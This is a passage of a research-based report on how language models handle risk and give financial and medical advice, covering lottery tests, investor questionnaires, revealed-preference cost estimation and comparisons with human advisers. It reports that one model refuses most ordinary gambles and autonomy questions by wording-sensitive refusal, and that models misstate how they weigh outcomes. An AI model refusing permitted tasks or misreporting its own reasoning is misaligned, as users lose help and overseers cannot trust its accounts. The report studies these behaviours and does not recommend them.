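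After training on all three sets, 98% of the model's answers to a direct question about its attitude to risk were risk-averse in the 2024 version, and all of them were in the 2025 version. The model's average stake in the $10 gamble fell from $5.65 to $1.05, and its score for investing in the index fund fell from 5.84 to 3.49 out of 10. Instructions did not easily undo the change. When told to love risk, the original model staked $8.16, but the fully trained one staked nothing. However, instructions easily overrode the caution of a version trained only for harmlessness, which staked $9.00 when told to love risk and 10 cents when told to avoid it.

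In the experiment, this training made this model more cautious, and the researchers found the same tendency in four others. Across the five, a 10% rise in the score on an ethics test was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking. It is less clear that the training changed how the models weigh outcomes. Examples that reward declining may teach a small model to decline in general, and the closest option to declining a gamble is to stake nothing. Caution was also not the only thing that changed, since Mistral's score on a test of recognising sentiment fell from 70% to 17%.

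In newer models, more safety training does not always mean more caution. OpenAI's models have become closer to risk-neutral in lotteries, even though the company trains them all for safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has moved in the opposite direction and often refuses to choose. It refused 69% of the token gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues asked it to take on a person's behalf, and they left it out of their main analysis. On a question about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first, but only 1% of the time when the sure option was. A considered dislike of risk would not depend on the order of the options, so the refusals probably come from a filter that reacts to wording.

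Too much caution also has drawbacks. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, a 2025 position paper, argues that training models too hard for harmlessness makes their health answers dangerously cautious. In finance, caution can also affect a model's forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues had Mistral models read company earnings calls and predict whether each firm would invest more. The average forecast fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the fully trained version. In this case, training changed the model's predictions as well as its choices.

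### Investor questionnaires

Brokers usually measure a client's attitude to risk with a questionnaire, and researchers can give the same one to a model. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* used seven questions from the broker Charles Schwab, two about how long the investor will leave the money invested and five about risk. The researchers told each model to suppose it was an individual investor, and ran the questionnaire 100 times for every setting. They then changed the opening line to describe a particular kind of investor. A higher score means more willingness to take risk.

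| Investor described in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

These models date from 2024, so their default scores are mostly of historical interest, and the comparison between rows is more informative. With no details, the three models' scores differ by only five points, but changing "risk-averse" to "risk-seeking" moves each score by 24 to 30 points. Unlike the fully trained Mistral, these models readily followed a simple instruction.

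The default scores are also hard to interpret. One question is about the investments the respondent owns or has owned. A model has never owned any, so its answer has to describe a fictional investor. The score then describes the investor the model defaults to without other information. That still matters for advice, because an assistant may default to much the same person when a client gives no details. But this default person may differ from one subject to another. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, used a psychological scale covering risks in separate areas of life and found that models' tolerance differed from area to area.

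### Working back from decisions

Questionnaires and lotteries do not show how a model would weigh a missed illness against a false alarm. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate that trade-off from the model's decisions. They call it a revealed preference because it is based on what the model chooses rather than how it describes itself.

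The method starts with a description of a patient. The researchers ask the model for the probability p that the patient has a certain disease. In a separate prompt, they ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They repeat this over many patients and look for the costs that best explain the choices. If a false alarm costs c_FP, a missed illness costs c_FN and deferring costs c_defer, the expected costs are:

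- diagnose: c_FP × (1 − p)
- rule out: c_FN × p
- defer: c_defer

A model doesn't always pick the cheapest option, so the researchers use a logit choice model, which makes cheaper options more likely but not certain. If L(a) is the expected cost of option a, the probability of choosing it is:

Pr(a) = exp(−L(a)) / [exp(−L(diagnose)) + exp(−L(rule out)) + exp(−L(defer))]

The computer then searches for the three costs that make the observed choices most probable. Only the ratios between these costs represent preferences. Doubling every cost does not change the ratios, but it makes the predicted choices less erratic.

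Suppose a model can only diagnose a disease or rule it out, and it diagnoses 17% of the patients to whom it gave a 10% chance of disease, 69% of those at 20% and 96% of those at 30%. With two options, the log odds of diagnosing are (c_FN + c_FP)p − c_FP, where p is the chance of disease the model gave, c_FN is the cost of a missed illness and c_FP is the cost of a false alarm. The line 24p − 4 fits these figures, so c_FP is 4 and c_FN is 20, a ratio of 5:1. The model is equally likely to diagnose or rule out at p = 1/6, the 17% threshold that a 5:1 ratio gave in the earlier hospital example. If it could also defer at a cost of 2, deferring would have the lowest expected cost for p between 10% and 50%.

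The estimate is accurate only if the model acts on the probability it states. If it stated one in six but acted on one in three, its real ratio would be 2:1, but the method would still give 5:1. Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of random errors of this kind by adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10%, which changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. It would be harder to detect a model that consistently acted on higher probabilities than it stated.

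They applied the method to two sets of patient data, on heart disease and diabetes, and two artificial sets that clinicians designed, on feverish children and crying infants. To test coherence, they counted how often the model's decision had the lowest expected loss, given its probabilities and the fitted losses. They repeated the count with the model's stated losses, and again after putting the true probability in the prompt and refitting the losses.

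| Model | Fitted costs | Costs the model claims | Fitted costs, true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 99% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 91% |

The fitted costs explain most decisions, so the models were not choosing at random. In several settings, though, the fit is weak evidence of coherence, because a model deferred almost every time and a very low cost of deferring would explain that behaviour whatever other factors affect its decisions.

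All of the models described their own trade-offs inaccurately, overstating how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm. Ouyang and colleagues had found that models that described themselves as risk-averse tended to choose safer investments, but getting the direction of a preference right is much easier than stating a ratio. Clinicians should not rely on an assistant's own account of how it weighs the two errors.

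Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target most often, but its ratio still moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% with minimal reasoning. Llama tended to overshoot, and DeepSeek moved in the wrong direction most often. These are older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

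A prompt meant to correct a model's probabilities can also change how it weighs outcomes, which makes it harder to separate wrong probabilities from wrong weighing. When the researchers supplied the true probability, the models deferred less, as though deferring now carried a larger penalty. Simulations that corrected the probability but left the weighing of outcomes unchanged did not predict which settings would improve, and the correlation between predicted and actual gains was slightly negative (−0.26).

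### Does a model advise others as it chooses for itself?

In most lotteries, a model chooses for itself, while an adviser chooses for somebody else. Mikaelson and colleagues compared the two by asking nine models to take the token gamble for themselves or for a human whose preferences they had to estimate. Five were more cautious for the human. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the largest gap, with a certainty equivalent of 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person. Claude Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. The other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B, made no meaningful distinction.

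That caution may rest on a mistaken idea of what people want. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer o1-mini, to predict the choices people had made among lotteries in a survey, given each person's age, sex, education, income and city. The models predicted that respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing would be more risk-averse than they were, though o1-mini came closer. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, prompts in Chinese produced worse predictions than prompts in English, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. Both models are now old, and a real adviser would know more about a client than these five facts. But an assistant that makes the same error will give too safe a portfolio to a risk-tolerant client who says nothing about risk.

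Realistic detail can also change a model's choices. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 13 scenarios on topics such as medicine, farming and the running of AI systems. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them, as their lottery choices would predict. The main exception was Opus 5, which was strongly risk-averse in six. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became strongly risk-averse when investing a schoolteachers' pension fund, where the choice was between a sure return of around 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. These two models' lottery choices therefore poorly predicted their behaviour in the scenario closest to financial advice.

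The change was not necessarily a fault. Opus 5 explained its choice by saying that the fund owed fixed pensions and that retired teachers could not easily absorb a loss. This explanation may not reflect what produced the answer, but both points concern risk capacity, and a good human adviser would raise them. A model that treated the pension fund like tokens would have been consistent, but it would have given worse advice.

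All of these gambles had even odds, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles unlikely but serious harms, such as a 2% chance of a heart attack or a small chance of losing a house. Advice about risk often concerns such harms.

### A real attitude or a product of the prompt?

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models have something like an attitude to risk. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through unpredictable wind, judged how urgently patients needed care and divided money among investments. In each task, they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision. The researchers compared how boldly participants acted when they gave the same danger rating, to distinguish a model that misjudges a risk from one that accepts it.

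The six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in the patient and investment tasks. The order was also the same in the drone task, except that xAI's Grok 4 moved from most cautious to boldest. The models were all close to the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. If this holds more widely, switching assistants will do little to give very cautious or very bold people a closer match to their own attitude to risk.

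Six models is a small sample, and a model's consistent habit of rating danger high or low could be mistaken for a consistent attitude to risk. Suppose two models take the same action in the same situation, but one habitually rates the danger at 80 and the other at 60. The first will look bolder in every task because it seems to accept more danger.

Other tests show how much a model's answers depend on the way options are presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of choices between sooner and later rewards, argues that a model whose answer flips when the options swap places is responding to the form of the question and has expressed no preference. Buchanan and Foster found a milder effect with portfolios. Their models nearly always ranked portfolios consistently and never preferred one that was worse on both return and risk. But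 adding a third portfolio that nobody should want changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Such shifts change the model's choice only when it rates the two almost equally, so its ranking is more dependable than any measure of its aversion to risk.

Consistent answers to a simple gamble are also a poor guide to what a model will recommend once a client mentions a pension. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave almost identical answers however Mikaelson and colleagues worded the token gamble. Opus 5 was much less steady, and its certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. The researchers suspect that the steady models simply calculate the gamble's average payoff, compare it with the sure amount and choose the larger, which gives the same answer in any wording. Among explanations for choices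 that followed the average, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6.

It is therefore reasonable to describe a model's default attitude to risk for a particular kind of task and prompt, but the evidence does not support a single γ or cost ratio that applies across subjects. A firm that wants to know how its assistant will treat a retired client with $100,000 has to test it on such clients, including some who say nothing about risk.

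## How well does AI investment advice fit the investor?

Several research groups have given models a set of client profiles and compared the portfolios they recommend. The results are easier to judge alongside those of human advisers, who often match portfolios to clients only roughly.

### How human advisers treat different clients

Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, found that Canadian advisers steered clients into similar portfolios whatever their risk preferences or stage of life. The data covered 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients between 1999 and 2012, according to Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), a summary of the published version. Advisers took some account of age and risk tolerance, but which adviser a client had explained one and a half times as much of the variation in portfolios as all the client's characteristics together.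 The adviser's own portfolio also predicted the client's well. Advisers led clients to take more risk, which raised expected returns, but the average client paid more than 2.7% a year in fees, which cancelled out the entire gain.

Clients may pick advisers who think as they do, so experiments with fictional clients give cleaner evidence. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment, run in Germany in 2015 with 424 independent advisers and 450 members of the public who had passed a short test of financial knowledge. Each participant saw five fictional clients, described by 14 characteristics, and decided how much of each client's retirement savings to put into risky assets.

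Professionals and the public both recommended more risk for clients with higher incomes, more wealth or less debt, and less for clients who were older, new to shares or averse to risk. They therefore considered clients' capacity for risk as well as their willingness to take it. Professionals responded more strongly than the public to the client's age and risk tolerance, but also to their own risk tolerance and income, which should have no bearing on somebody else's portfolio. Commissions can't explain this, because nobody had anything to sell in the experiment. However, the researchers wrote to 10,000 advisers, and the few who took part may not be typical.

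### One answer outweighs the rest

A language model can ignore most of what a client tells it when giving investment advice. Ross and Lo found that OpenAI models relied mainly on clients' stated risk tolerance and very little on their income. They tested the models on 1,000 synthetic clients whose age, income (from $15,000 to $920,000), savings, debt and six other details varied almost independently, so that their effects could be separated. The models divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo then fitted simpler statistical models to predict, from the client's details, how much went into shares, bonds, cash and so on. The weight of each detail in these predictions indicates how much the language model relied on it.

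To put the weights into one number, Ross and Lo express each as a share s of the total, square the shares and add them up:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

If an adviser gives four details equal weight, concentration is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, the lowest possible value with four details. If risk tolerance carries 88% of the weight and the other three details carry 4% each, concentration is 0.88² + 3 × 0.04² = 0.78. GPT-4o's concentration for shares was also 0.78, although it had more than four details to consider.

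Ross and Lo summarise the weight of risk tolerance as 57% to 88% across most models, with GPT-5.4 using the details more evenly. Their detailed results for shares and bonds go somewhat lower:

| Weight of stated risk tolerance | Shares | Shares, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
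| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

The full GPT-5.4's advice on how much to keep in cash reflected capacity to some extent, since it depended most on the client's liquid assets.

The models almost never searched the web unless Ross and Lo required it. When they did search, all four spread the money more widely, and GPT-4o's cash recommendations became much less dependent on risk tolerance (42% of the weight, down from 82%). But the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. For the full GPT-5.4, the average overlap between portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Ross and Lo suggest that searching drew these models towards a common set of current products.

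In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles. They also found that the models relied heavily on the client's answer about risk tolerance and, according to Ross and Lo, regarded this as broadly appropriate. The simplest form of the Merton rule partly supports that view, since it also fits the portfolio to the investor only through risk aversion, γ. But most people have wages or bills, and a model that gives income almost no weight will miss how much a secure salary can raise the right share of risky assets. The client's answer about risk tolerance may also be unreliable.

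The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. The synthetic clients' details varied independently, so a 25-year-old could have millions in both savings and debt, and the weights might differ in a sample of real households. Ross and Lo did not give human advisers the same task, so there are no human results to compare with their concentration figures.

*LLM's in Risk Profiling* (UZH Department of Finance, 2025) describes a study that gave ten client cases to bankers, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. It reports that the chatbots' risk profiles did not differ significantly from the bankers' in about half the cases, but that the chatbots often used simple rules and missed important details. A follow-up by Rumpf's group, *From humans to algorithms* (2026), compared professionals, lay people and language models. According to *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues,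 2026), the follow-up's main result was that the models were far more sensitive than people to stated risk preferences, but their recommendations also varied a good deal at random. A client who wants to take risks, says so and can afford the losses may therefore be more likely to get a risky portfolio from a model than from a human adviser with cautious tastes.

### Cautious models and expensive advisers

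*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) measured how much advisers' own tastes affect their advice. It surveyed 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe in late 2019 and early 2020. On average, the advisers kept 41% of their own money in shares, while their real clients held 28%. Advisers whose own holding was 31 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had clients with roughly 5 points more in shares. The link was weaker for older and more experienced advisers.

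The advisers also chose one of seven portfolios, from very safe to very risky, for each of ten fictional wealthy clients. Here the advisers' own investments mattered only for the riskiest options, which advisers with riskier portfolios of their own were more likely to recommend.

In the 2025 draft, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite advised the same ten clients. When the prompt included an adviser's personal profile and investments, Gemini's recommendations followed that adviser's tastes, but GPT-4o's hardly did. Without the profile, neither model's recommendations did. Both models were more cautious than the advisers, whose average choice was 3.68 on the seven-step scale. Without the profile, GPT-4o's average was 0.19 steps below the advisers' average and Gemini's was 1.15 steps below.

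The version of the study published in July 2026 covers nine models. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of them recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. But some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one set-up of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' recommendations. That match is weak evidence of good fit, because a model could produce the same spread while giving the riskier portfolios to the wrong clients.

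The researchers estimated what £100,000 would become after 20 years:

| Source of advice | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Advisers' average recommendation, before fees | £230,700 |
| Advisers' average recommendation, after a 1% annual fee | £190,300 |
| Most cautious AI set-up, no fee | £189,100 |

The advisers' portfolios earn about 4.3% a year before fees, and the most cautious AI portfolios earn about 3.2%. The difference is close to a typical adviser's fee. If the adviser charges more than 1.03%, a client of even the most cautious model ends up richer than the adviser's client.

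These figures estimate wealth rather than fit. An investor who cared only about the average outcome (γ = 0) could rank the three options by them, but anyone else would also want to know how much the outcomes vary. The researchers respond that the models' caution added little safety. In the draft, moving one step down the scale lowers the yearly return by about 1 point and volatility over ten years by only about 0.35 points. With that trade-off, hardly anyone should choose a safe portfolio. But in the earlier example with shares, each extra point of return came with 3.6 points of yearly volatility, and a client who may need the money soon faces swings closer to those.

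The comparison also uses the advisers' average as the standard, although their own preferences affected some of their choices. The fictional clients were rich enough to absorb large losses, so the same caution might suit someone with $5,000 in savings much better.

### A lifetime of following the advice

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to an AI adviser and then request advice on how much to spend and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% of people mentioned a dollar amount.

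The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22, in which people took the advice of GPT-5.2 every year:

1. The simulated person sends a prompt written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 replies in up to 200 words.
3. A second model turns the reply into amounts to spend, save and put into each kind of investment.
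4. The simulation draws the year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, and the next year starts from the result.

The advice was a clear improvement, by the standards of economic theory, on what respondents were already doing. A third of them owned no shares, and shares made up about 30% of savings on average. Taking the advice once would raise that average by about 5 percentage points. In a simulation where people took the advice every year, nearly all came to own shares, mostly through diversified funds. At some ages, the proportion of their savings in shares was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of respondents the same age. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had under $10,000 in savings, but almost everyone in the simulation had passed that amount by age 30.

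The largest gains therefore require investors to follow the advice for decades. Choukhmane and colleagues say that they measured the effect of following the advice, not receiving it.

The researchers also estimated which preferences would best explain the recommendations. Risk aversion came out at γ = 5.3 for both GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. At that γ, and with the earlier assumptions about the market, the simple Merton rule would put only 29% of savings in shares, whereas GPT-5.2 recommended around 65% on average. The figures are compatible because the researchers' model includes future wages and state pensions, which work much like a safe asset.

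The estimate for patience was less plausible. It implied that people value spending next year about 3% more than the same spending this year, whereas economists normally expect them to value it slightly less. GPT-5.2 advised people to save heavily while working and spend little of their savings in retirement. More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were no more than 4% of savings, in line with a well-known rule of thumb. Withdrawals were almost always higher under the researchers' model of sensible behaviour.

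### When circumstances change

GPT-5.2 gave poor advice on handling financial shocks. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much. Many of them had enough savings to go on living almost as before, and in the researchers' model, spending hardly fell.

GPT-5.2 was no better at responding to the market. Suppose an investor wants 60% in shares, and a good year raises that to 66%. An investor with constant risk aversion (γ) should sell some shares to return to 60%, but the advice typically left the portfolio at about 66%. Each percentage point of market-driven drift changed the recommended allocation by about one point, compared with about half a point in studies of real households. This was partly because GPT-5.2's advice tended to cover where to put new savings and leave existing investments alone. A portfolio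 that suited its owner at age 35 may therefore become much too risky after a long boom, even if none of the advice was obviously bad.

Better prompting solved part of the problem. Choukhmane and colleagues wrote a detailed prompt that listed the person's circumstances, stated what returns to expect and asked for professional advice that considered the person's whole lifetime. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered faster, and the proportion of withdrawals at or below 4% dropped from 98% to 9%. The failure to rebalance remained, so it can't be explained by users forgetting to describe their portfolios.

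### Who asks, and how the model answers

People also got different advice because they asked in different ways. When the simulation used only prompts by people with low financial literacy, GPT-5.2 recommended putting 2.4 percentage points less in shares and other risky assets than it did for the high-literacy group, and wealth at 60 was about 4% lower. Prompts by people who had never used AI for financial advice led to wealth about 6% lower, mainly because the model recommended saving less. With women's prompts, it recommended putting 3.5 percentage points less in risky assets than with men's, and wealth at 60 was about 4% lower.

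The gap between men and women could come from what they write or from how the model treats them. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". With the same added sentence, prompts by women led the model to recommend 0.92 points less in risky assets than prompts by men. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" to an otherwise identical prompt lowered the recommendation by another 0.54 points. About two-thirds of the combined 1.46-point gap therefore came from what people wrote, and one-third from how the model responded to the stated gender.

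Men wrote more about shares and investment strategy, and women more about debt and savings products. Some of that may reflect real differences in what they want, and advice that responds to it may fit them better. The effect of the gender label is harder to defend. Choukhmane and colleagues say the model may be making a reasonable guess about risk tolerance or repeating a stereotype from its training data. In either case, a woman with the same attitude to risk as a man who gives the same prompt gets slightly worse advice.

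The harm to any one person is small. By the loss formula from the portfolio example, an investor with γ = 4 and $100,000 loses about 20 cents a year from an error of 0.54 points if the portfolio is otherwise right. The loss is larger if the advice was already too cautious. The gap was also larger among prompts in which people stated their own gender.

### Too cautious compared with what?

Baeckström and Matkovskyy found most models too cautious, while Choukhmane and colleagues found that following a model would lead most people to take more risk than they do now. Both findings can be right because the studies compare the advice with different alternatives.

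Researchers who compare AI advice with professional advisers' recommendations assume that those recommendations suit the client and that the client could get them. If they use an economic life-cycle model instead, which calculates the best saving and investment plan over a lifetime, they assume that they know the odds and have given the simulated person realistic preferences. Comparing the advice with people's current behaviour requires only the assumption that they would otherwise carry on as they are. But many different portfolios would be an improvement for someone who keeps everything in a savings account, so improvement alone is weak evidence that the advice fits.

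The simple Merton rule can show all three kinds of comparison at once. Suppose a free assistant treats everybody as having γ = 5.3 and puts 29% of their savings in shares. A human adviser finds exactly the right portfolio for each client but charges 1% a year. With the same market as before, and no wages, these are the yearly losses relative to the right portfolio without a fee:

| | No shares | Free assistant, 29% in shares | Perfect adviser, 1% fee |
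|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with γ = 2 | 1.93% | 0.75% | 1.00% |
| Investor with γ = 4 | 0.96% | 0.06% | 1.00% |
| Investor with γ = 8 | 0.48% | 0.13% | 1.00% |

The assistant's portfolio is far too cautious for the bold investor, who should hold 77% in shares. It is still better than holding no shares, by 1.18 points a year, and slightly better than perfect advice at the adviser's current price. If the adviser charged 0.5%, the bold investor would be better off paying for the advice. The other two investors would still be better off with the free assistant, even though its portfolio isn't tailored to them.

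This example undervalues advisers who also help with tax or debt, or who talk a client out of selling in a crash. But it assumes that advisers fit portfolios perfectly, which none in the studies above did. It also ignores the investor's capacity to bear losses. For someone who must pay a large bill next year, 29% in shares may be worse than none.

### People who would otherwise have no adviser

The case for AI advice is strongest for people like those in the "no shares" column. Baeckström and Matkovskyy cite figures showing that only 10% of UK adults and 27% of US adults use a financial adviser, and that cost and lack of trust deter many of the rest. Tim de Silva, who co-wrote the lifetime simulation study, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that AI is not about to replace advisers for the wealthy but can help people who can't afford one.

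Many people without an adviser ask friends and relatives about investing, and findings by Rumpf and colleagues suggest that this keeps some of them out of the stock market. For a young person on a low income without a degree, professionals tended to recommend investing more in shares than the person's peers or elders did. For the people who most often see an adviser, such as well-off graduates over 50, professionals tended to recommend less than peers did. An assistant that gives young savers something close to professional advice would therefore fill a gap in the advice they get now.

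Differences between groups of users weaken this argument a little. People with low financial literacy are probably among those with the most to gain, and their prompts led GPT-5.2 to recommend less in shares. But the difference was only about 2 points, while following the advice for years raised shareholdings by as much as 40 points, so these users would still gain a great deal.

It is more doubtful whether investors would act on the advice, and for how long. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) provides some evidence that people do follow a chatbot's advice. In an online experiment, participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the proportion who chose it by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the proportion choosing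 the better one fell by almost 30 points. Human advisers with an incentive to persuade had significantly less influence. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

The experiment covered only one choice between two funds, not 40 years of saving, but it shows how easily the same influence could harm people. De Silva points out that developers know how many people ask their models about money and may have an incentive to sell them particular products. GPT-5.2 already mentioned Vanguard products in 7% of its replies, although fewer than 3% of the survey's respondents had named any specific fund or share. If fund companies could pay for such mentions, users might end up paying for the advice through higher charges on the funds it recommends.

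## What if the client's stated risk tolerance is unreliable?

Most models base a portfolio mainly on what the client says about risk. Ross and Lo warn that such statements are a noisy measure of what the client wants. Researchers can estimate the noise by asking the same people the same question again.

### How steady the answers are

Bakshi and colleagues used two such retests. In the first, a US household survey, 3,712 people chose one of four statements in 2007 and again in 2009, ranging from being unwilling to take any financial risk to taking substantial risks for substantial returns. In 2009, 41% chose a different statement, and the researchers report that 7.5% moved by two levels or more. The correlation between the two years' answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that people kept the same order from most cautious to boldest.

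The second retest comes from a laboratory study in Basel and Berlin, in which people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. Six months later, about a third of the 109 people retested in Berlin had moved by two points or more, and one in six by three or more. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.54. No financial crisis occurred between them, so the 2008 crash can't fully explain why people's answers change.

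Some changes in a client's stated risk tolerance reflect real changes in preference. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, concludes that people's attitudes to risk are moderately stable but shift with age, economic crises, emotions and stress. An adviser may still want to ignore some of these shifts. A client in a bad mood may really want less risk that day, but that is a poor reason to change a retirement portfolio.

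Sahm (2007), in *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, used ten years of survey answers from 12,003 Americans aged 45 to 70 to study what changes risk tolerance. The survey asked whether they would swap a secure income for a job with an even chance of doubling their lifetime income or cutting it by a third, then varied the size of the cut. People became a little less tolerant of risk as they aged and when the economy weakened. Job loss, serious illness, and changes in income or wealth made little difference. Lasting differences between people accounted for 73% of the variation that Sahm could explain. But the temporary variation she could not explain was more than ten times as large as all the explained variation. She treats it as survey error, although some of it may be real change whose causes the survey missed.

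If risk attitudes drifted a great deal, answers given many years apart would agree much less than answers given months apart. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, found a correlation of about 0.5 between self-reports five years apart, with little further decline over ten years. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed far more data, from 579,114 people, and found a clearer decline over time. Using a method that separates gradual change from random error, they estimated the reliability of self-rated willingness to take risks at 0.61, so random error makes up about 39% of the variation in answers at any one time.

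### The same client, asked twice

To see how much this noise affects advice, Bakshi and colleagues drew 800 households from the US survey. They gave seven models each household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, and asked how much of the financial assets to hold in shares. They asked once with the household's 2007 answer to the risk question and once with its 2009 answer, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. For 200 households, they also repeated identical prompts to measure how much the advice varied by chance.

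The table gives the average change in the recommended holding of shares, in percentage points:

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
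| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

Depending on the model, the advice would have moved by 20 points or more for 23% to 35% of households. Rewording the prompt to tell the models to act in the client's best interest, or to have the client speak in the first person, changed the average swing by at most 2.5 points. The laboratory ratings moved the advice by similar amounts, 11 to 18 points.

The models changed their advice by 19.5 to 28.5 points for each level of stated risk tolerance. Other things equal, real households one level apart differ by only about 10 points in the shares they hold. This is weak evidence that the models overreact, because many people never get round to adjusting their portfolios.

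A further test tried every risk-tolerance answer from 0 to 10 for each of 100 other households. At an answer of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any household, whatever its age or wealth. Risk aversion alone can't justify that in the simple Merton model, where even an investor with a risk aversion of γ = 20 would hold about 8% in shares. Someone who needs the money soon may have good reason to hold none, but that reason depends on risk capacity, and both language models gave all 100 households the same recommendation.

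### Who gets the least stable advice

Clients under 40 had the largest swings, averaging 20.4 points across the seven models, compared with 10.0 for clients aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often (53% of those eligible for the audit, against 34% of the oldest group). The models' recommendations also shifted more when a young client's answer changed, because the models limit how much older clients hold in shares. For the most risk-tolerant answer on the 0–10 scale, they recommended 85% in shares for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over.

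Less wealthy households had larger swings too. Swings averaged 17.1 points in the third of households with the lowest net worth and 11.2 in the third with the highest. But the less wealthy households were also younger, with a median age of 40 compared with 55. Before adjusting for other factors, a tenfold increase in net worth went with a swing 2.2 points smaller. When Bakshi and colleagues held age, income and education fixed, that difference shrank to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Each extra decade of age still went with a swing 2.5 points smaller. The audit left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so it can't show how stable the advice is for people with almost no savings.

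### How far should the advice move?

Advice should respond to a changed answer to some extent, since a client whose attitude has changed needs a different portfolio. To work out how far, Bakshi and colleagues use a method that Truman Kelley published in 1927 for interpreting educational tests. It treats a client's answer x as the sum of their true attitude t and random noise e:

x = t + e

The reliability of the answer, ρ, is the proportion of the variance in people's answers that comes from their true attitudes. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the next, the two answers correlate only because of true attitudes, so their correlation equals ρ. For the US survey, this gives ρ = 0.47.

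An adviser also knows facts such as the client's age and wealth, which predict part of the answer. Let m be the answer that the facts predict, and R² the proportion of the variance in answers that they account for, which is 0.21 in the survey. If noise is unrelated to the facts, everything that the facts predict is true attitude. The unpredicted part of the answer, x − m, then makes up 1 − R² of the total variance. Of that, ρ − R² is attitude and the rest is noise. Dividing one by the other gives the fraction of a surprising answer that the adviser should believe:

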